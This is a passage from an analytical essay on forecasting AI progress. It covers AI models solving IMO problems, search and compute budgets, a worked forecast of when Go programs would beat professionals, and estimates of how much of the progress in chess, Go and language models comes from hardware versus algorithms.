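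The other four perfect scores come from a test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Jurnalul points out that AI agents based on Claude did the grading, which many newspapers failed to mention. One of the models the agents graded came from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate experiment that makes the general claim more believable. Five models attempted the six problems, which appeared after all the models had finished training. A proof got 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step was missing. A different AI model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The grading was unofficial but stricter than the IMO's, which gives credit for partial progress. By late 2026 there is good reason to believe that the best models can solve a whole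 IMO paper, even if the two official perfect scores need firmer confirmation.

### Search inside current systems

The companies with the strongest models say little about how they use test-time compute. Google said in 2025 that its Deep Think model explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them. OpenAI has said that its reasoning models are language models trained with reinforcement learning, which does not rule out running many copies at once. Neither company has disclosed how many solutions its systems write or how they choose among them.

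Nvidia's system is the best documented. Moshkov and colleagues published its models, code and computing costs. For each problem it works as follows.

1. Three versions of the model write 384 proofs between them. Each gets eight different sets of instructions, such as to look for counterexamples or to break the problem into smaller results, and writes 16 proofs for each set.
2. Two of the versions judge every proof eight times each. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements call it complete and correct.
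3. If none passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best proofs found so far, attaches the judges' criticisms, and asks the models for 192 revised proofs.
4. It repeats this for up to eight rounds in all, and then uses 48 further judgements per finalist to choose what to submit.

This is a search, and it can write up to 1,728 proofs for one problem. Unlike AlphaGo's search, it works with complete proofs, so the judges never have to predict whether a partial argument will succeed. It keeps a pool of the best attempts and tries to improve them, rather than passing results back up a tree to decide which early step to explore again.

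Much of the training also goes to judging proofs. One of the three versions was trained on 414,890 examples, about 70% of which were for assessing proofs or assessing other assessments.

All six submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes and took 1,464 GPU-hours in total, or about ten GPU-days per problem. Two years earlier, AlphaProof needed hundreds of TPU-days for a hard problem. The comparison is loose because the chips are different and Nvidia's models had far more weights, but it suggests that the compute needed per problem fell sharply.

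Longer search helped little on the hardest problems. Nvidia's system earned full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6. By the end of the contest, its judges estimated the total at 32 instead of 30, and a separate panel of AI models made the same mistake on the same two problems. Sixteen judgements are much less reassuring when the judges make the same errors. The team let the program keep running after the deadline, and after more than eight hours it found a better proof for problem 6, which human mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7. Its solution to problem 3 did not improve.

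In development tests, doubling the number of attempts by one version of the model added little, but a second version solved problems that the first could not. AutoFyn's results fit this. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its maker's own software and 32.0 in AutoFyn's, which organises a model's repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points. But none of the 18 runs with models weaker than Claude Fable 5 solved problem 3 with either kind of software.

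## How a forecaster can separate theory, engineering and compute

People usually argue about what caused a breakthrough after it has happened, when it is easy to find reasons it was bound to happen. A forecaster has to separate the causes beforehand, with less information, but can write down each estimate for others to check. One method has six steps.

1. **State the claim.** Say whether the forecast is about whether a result will come, by what method, when, or from whom.
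2. **List the components.** For each pair that has to work together, note whether anyone has shown that it does.
3. **Measure the return to compute.** Keep the method fixed and record how much performance rises each time the compute doubles.
4. **Look for unused compute.** Compare the most that anyone has used on the problem with the most that a rich sponsor could afford.
5. **Estimate the chance that a sponsor will try.**
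6. **Give a range of dates.** Work out one date for a serious attempt and another for no attempt, and vary the assumptions.

Pairs are worth checking because two parts can each work well alone and still fail together, as DeepSeek found when it added tree search to a language model. The method has to stay fixed in the third step because programs and computers usually improve at the same time. If a program is improved and moved to a faster machine in the same year, its new rating doesn't show which change helped.

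Unused compute matters because a company can add it almost at once. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traces the cost of the hardware behind chess and Go programs. In chess the cost peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov. In Go it jumped in 2008, when MoGo ran on a supercomputer, and again with AlphaGo. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the years without such jumps would have missed all three.

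### Go in the middle of 2015

Suppose a forecaster had tried this on 1 July 2015 to predict when a program would beat a top professional at Go without a handicap. Darkforest was not yet playing in public, and DeepMind had said nothing about AlphaGo.

| Pair of components | Evidence by July 2015 |
|---|---|
| Tree search and rollouts | Worked in all the leading Go programs |
| Policy network and tree search | Worked. The combination beat the network alone in 87% of games |
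| Value network and self-play | Worked in backgammon, but reached only about 13 kyu in Go |
| Value network and tree search | Nobody had shown it in a strong Go program |

The evidence for policy networks was good. Maddison and colleagues' network predicted expert moves as accurately as a 6 dan human. Clark and Storkey's network was weaker, but it won some games against Fuego, a leading tree-search program, while using a fraction of the playing time. The forecaster could therefore count on a program combining a policy network with tree search, but not on a network that could judge who was winning.

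The best programs often lost to professionals even with a four-stone handicap, so five stones is a reasonable guess at the gap between the programs and the top players. DeepMind's figure of 230 rating points a stone did not appear until January 2016, so this example assumes 200, which makes the gap 1,000 points. A forecaster could have checked that assumption by making a program play itself at a handicap.

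*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected tests of how much Go programs improved when they ran more simulations per move. Each doubling of simulations added roughly 100 rating points, with smaller gains as the programs got stronger. Maddison and colleagues' results imply a gain of about 60 points per doubling for a program with a policy network. At that rate, closing the gap through compute alone would take about 17 doublings.

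Go programs were not using all the compute available to them. Zen had played professionals on 22 to 26 processor cores, whereas a university group had run MoGo on 3,200 in 2008. That is more than 120 times as many, or about seven doublings, and Google could presumably have afforded more. But extra machines help less than faster ones, and in one of the tests that Grace reproduces, clusters without shared memory gained less from each doubling. At 60 points per doubling, seven doublings would add 420 points.

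The remaining 580 points have to come from better methods and from chips that do not exist yet. According to Grace, Go programs had gained about a stone a year for three decades, roughly half of it from hardware. At half a stone a year, better methods add 100 points. If speed doubles every 18 months, cheaper hardware adds another 40.

580 / (100 + 40) ≈ 4.1 years with a sponsor, or about August 2019.

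1,000 / (100 + 40) ≈ 7.1 years without one, or about August 2022.

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new number of years with a sponsor.

| Assumption | Central value | Less favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the top professionals | 5 stones | 6 stones: 5.6 years | 4 stones: 2.7 years |
| Rating points per stone | 200 | 250: 5.0 years | 150: 2.9 years |
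| Points per doubling of compute | 60 | 40: 5.7 years | 100: 1.8 years |
| Doublings a sponsor can add at once | 7 | 4: 5.4 years | 10: 2.9 years |
| Yearly gain from better methods | Half a stone | A quarter: 6.4 years | One stone: 2.4 years |
| All five together | 4.1 years | 15 years | As long as it takes to build |

Changing any single assumption moves the forecast date by no more than about two and a half years, but changing them together gives dates ranging from "as soon as someone builds it" to 2030. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nine months after the date of this imaginary forecast, which is earlier than any single change would have implied.

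The forecaster still has to judge whether anyone will try. Three of the four people who wrote the December 2014 paper worked for Google or DeepMind, so it seems fair to assume an even chance that a large company was already making a serious attempt. The forecaster can give such an attempt a 20% chance of succeeding by the end of 2016, because it would succeed by then only under the favourable assumptions. The probability of a win by then is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

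The extra work barely changes the forecast for those 18 months. Someone who simply said "ten years", meaning an even chance of a win within ten years and the same chance every year, would also have put the probability at about 10% (1 − 0.5^0.15). The two forecasts differ more for later dates. If there is an 80% chance that a company tries early enough to win by the end of 2019, a 55% chance that such an attempt succeeds, and a 25% chance of a win by then if no company tries, the total is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 49%, against 27% for "ten years".

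The calculation is more useful for showing what news should have changed the forecast. If a value network had proved to be worth 400 points, the wait with a sponsor would have dropped from 4.1 years to (580 − 400)/140, or about 1.3 years. But only people at DeepMind could have known how well its value network was doing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting AI, lists this as a weakness of all models built on compute. Gains from better algorithms may matter more than hardware, and they are hard to forecast when companies keep their techniques secret.

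### Why shares of credit are not unique

In this example, the 420 points are the gain from adding compute to the programs of 2015. A better program might have gained more or less from the same machines, so compute would not necessarily have deserved 42% of the credit just because it closed 420 points of a 1,000-point gap.

Let S(method, compute) be the rating of a program that uses a given method on a given amount of compute. The ratings below are invented.

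| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| New method | 1,700 | 2,600 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right adds 1,100 points. If the new method comes first, it adds 200 and the compute then adds 900. If the compute comes first, it adds 300 and the method then adds 800. So the method deserves either 18% or 73% of the credit, and nothing in the table favours one answer over the other. The difference of 600 points is the interaction,

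S(new, new) − S(new, old) − S(old, new) + S(old, old) = 2,600 − 1,700 − 1,800 + 1,500 = 600.

Neither the method nor the compute produces these 600 points alone.

A common solution is to average over both orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. The method then gets (200 + 800)/2 = 500 points and the compute (300 + 900)/2 = 600. These shares add up to the total and don't depend on which factor is counted first. But the rule splits the interaction equally, which is only a convention. It also doesn't measure how much longer the result would have taken without one of the two, which is what a forecaster usually wants to know.

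The shares also depend on the scale. Suppose we measure each version of the program by its expected score against a professional rated 2,600. The Elo formula gives scores of 0.2%, 1%, 0.6% and 50%, reading across the rows. Whichever factor is added second now gets about 99% of the credit, although the programs are the same.

A forecaster who treats theory, engineering and compute as three separate factors has six orders to average over and eight versions to test, and some of those versions can't exist. For example, it's unclear what it would mean to run the theory of 2015 with the engineering of 1995 on a machine from 2005.

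Even the simple table is hard to fill in. In chess, people have tested modern software at the speed of old computers, but the rating list that *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* started from had no results for old software on modern computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes testing old and new programs with both small and large amounts of compute, using a third program to check the ratings. It also points out that some of the knowledge in modern programs, such as learned heuristics and opening books, came from large computers. Results in the "new method, old compute" box therefore depend partly on new compute.

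*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a test of this kind on programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. Researchers revived old machines and compared 2019 solvers on hardware from about 1999 with solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. This is about as clean as such a comparison gets, though it covers only two of the four combinations of old and new solvers and hardware.

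### Measured splits in chess and Go

Grace's 2013 survey is the best-known attempt to divide progress between hardware and software. It covers SAT solvers, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed from half as much to about as much as better hardware in these areas. Chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Grace attributed about half of the improvement in each game to hardware.

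*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) explains how one researcher separated the contributions of hardware and software. She measured the gain from a doubling of hardware, multiplied it by the number of doublings, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. This method therefore credits software with any gain from the interaction between the two.

The chess figure is based on shaky measurements, as Grace says. In 2008 the Swedish rating association moved to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a newer type of operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. After subtracting the likely effect of the cores and the operating system, she attributed 0 to 30 points to the doubled speed. Programmers on chess forums usually estimate that doubling the speed adds 60 points. If speed doubles every 18 months, these estimates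 imply that hardware accounts for between 0 and 40 of the 50 points gained each year, or up to 80%. "About half" is a fair summary of that range, but it was not measured.

A popular estimate of 200 points for each extra level of search implies that hardware was responsible for all progress in chess programs between 1978 and 1989, which Grace found implausible. Software clearly improves on its own too, because the chess program Rybka gained about 200 points between versions 1.1 and 4.1 on equivalent hardware.

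In Go, the estimate of how many stones of strength hardware added depends on how many rating points a stone is worth. If each doubling of computing power added 100 points, hardware added about 67 points a year. That is about half a stone a year if a stone is worth 133 points, or a third if it is worth 200.

Grace also warned readers to treat many of her estimates as optimistic, because people prefer to write about problems where progress is fast. She preferred results from competitions, where the organisers choose the problems before they know how programs will do. In her Go data, nearly all the programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups, so the trend was weak evidence of what a company with a large team would do.

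Thompson and colleagues gathered ratings for 31 chess programs and 104 Go programs, and fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go, or a little over 70 per doubling. Differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in the chess ratings and 49% in the Go ratings.

These percentages measure how tightly the ratings cluster around the line, not how much of the progress came from compute. If programs with the same compute differed more in strength, the percentage would fall even if the slope stayed the same. The same paper can support a much higher figure for Go. Compute used for Go nearly doubled every year after 1990, which would add about 71 points a year at 246 points for each tenfold increase. Ratings rose by an average of 84 points a year, so by this calculation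 compute was responsible for 85% of the progress. This is a loose estimate because the two averages cover different periods.

The line also attributes to compute the gains from any method that improved at the same time. Thompson and colleagues accept this, and say that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. Grace's half and their 88% for chess can therefore both be right, because Grace instead credited software with all the progress that hardware alone could not explain.

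### Language models

Language models have made the same question commercially important, because a company that knows how fast methods improve can work out how much compute it will need. Researchers usually measure this improvement by how much less training compute a new model needs to match an old one.

Image recognition is a first example of how unstable these estimates are. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the compute needed to match the winning network of 2012 fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI objected in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that this result was sensitive to the choice of benchmark and performance level. A later estimate for the same field, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is a halving every 9 months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months.

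For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to keep the method fixed while the compute varied. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C. Then they assumed that

C = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the return to compute and b the quality of the method. To find k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The four models in each family differ in size, but Meta trained them in the same way, so any difference between them should come from compute. The average was k = 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of

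e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

Because the formula is exponential, the answer is sensitive to the value of k. With k = 0.20, from the LLaMA 2 family, the factor is 4. With k = 0.12, from LLaMA 3.1, it is about 20. A low k means that compute contributes little, so the formula attributes nearly all the progress to methods. With statistical uncertainty included, the factor ranges from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

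*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the well-known improvements by removing them from small models, and could account for a factor of less than 10. Adding other people's estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100.

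They found most of the rest by training models of different sizes. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. Transformers, the design that replaced them, handle many words in parallel. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend is extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and all the improvements together cut it by a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from two changes whose value grows with the amount of compute used, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text.

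These figures fill in the two-by-two table. The new methods contribute a factor of about 8 if they come before the compute, and a factor in the thousands if they come after it. The larger figure is extrapolated from models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the biggest of which had 29 million weights, and a slightly different slope for LSTMs would change it a good deal.

Two of their other findings make it hard to give a single rate of progress. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together produced a factor of only 7.9 because some of them overlapped. (The factor of nine for KataGo's techniques came from the same kind of multiplication, so it may also be inaccurate.) The rate also depends on the baseline. For a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network on each word, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but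 stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

Training compute for the most expensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The table combines that rate with three estimates of progress in methods and divides the credit between compute and methods on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Compute's share of progress |
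|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 62% (47% to 73%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | 47% (29% to 100%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the largest budgets | 2.1 times | 68% |

The central estimates are fairly close to Grace's "about half", but the middle row is consistent with almost any answer. Other estimates are higher still, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from 3 to 60 times a year.

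Methods that work well only at scale are particularly hard to forecast, because nobody can see their value in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers who are short of compute have no reason to look for such methods, and could not confirm that they worked if they found them. Go is a plausible example, because the researchers who trained a small convolutional network in 2008 could not have known that one six times as deep would play at the level of a strong amateur.

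A forecaster who measures how much extra compute helps while keeping the method fixed will tend to be too pessimistic about the moment when there is enough compute to use a new method. In the Go example, the gain from such a method would be counted only in the half stone a year attributed to better methods. That figure is an average over three decades in which nobody could train a deep network.

### Expert judgement and hindsight

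Asking experts may not help a forecaster when the inputs are this uncertain. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. People still repeat this claim, but it is wrong, or at least unsupported. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed.

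The experts still disagreed, so most of them must have been far off. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied five famous claims about AI, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. But five claims chosen for being famous are a small and unrepresentative sample, much like the surviving forecasts for Go.

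AI Impacts is slightly less critical, guessing that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative. It found only one plausible bias of significant size, toward early dates, which could arise because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Simon's chess forecast fits this pattern, but most of the recorded errors about Go were forecasts of dates that were too late. Moving every expert's date later to correct for the bias would have made Coulom's forecast less accurate.

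Models also give wrong forecasts when their inputs are wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that progress has been faster than the best-known compute-based models of general AI assumed, and that newer data moves their central estimates from about 2040 to about 2030. But a reader can see which input was wrong and replace it, which isn't possible when an expert just says "maybe ten years".

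A model built after the event has a different weakness, hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once you know it. The worked example for Go is vulnerable to this because anyone choosing its central values today knows when AlphaGo won. Changing just two of them, to 100 points per doubling and ten doublings from a sponsor, gives 1,000 points and closes the whole gap at once. The table lists both values as defensible alternatives, so a writer who wanted AlphaGo to look predictable could have started with them.

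Relying on memory doesn't correct for this, which is one reason to give less weight to forecasts of a quick win that were first published after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

A forecaster can check the method by running the same steps, with the same central values, on problems where the breakthrough didn't come. In 1997, a forecaster could have estimated how far a rich sponsor could scale up Deep Blue's hardware, and asked when a program would beat the best Go players. Nobody had yet measured how much Go programs improved with more compute, so the forecaster should have stopped at the third step. Someone who used the figure from chess instead would have predicted a Go champion much too early.

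Writing the forecast down before the event is better still, as Christiano did for the mathematical olympiad. Three years later, anyone could see that he had given the gold medal a low probability, so he could not claim to have expected it.
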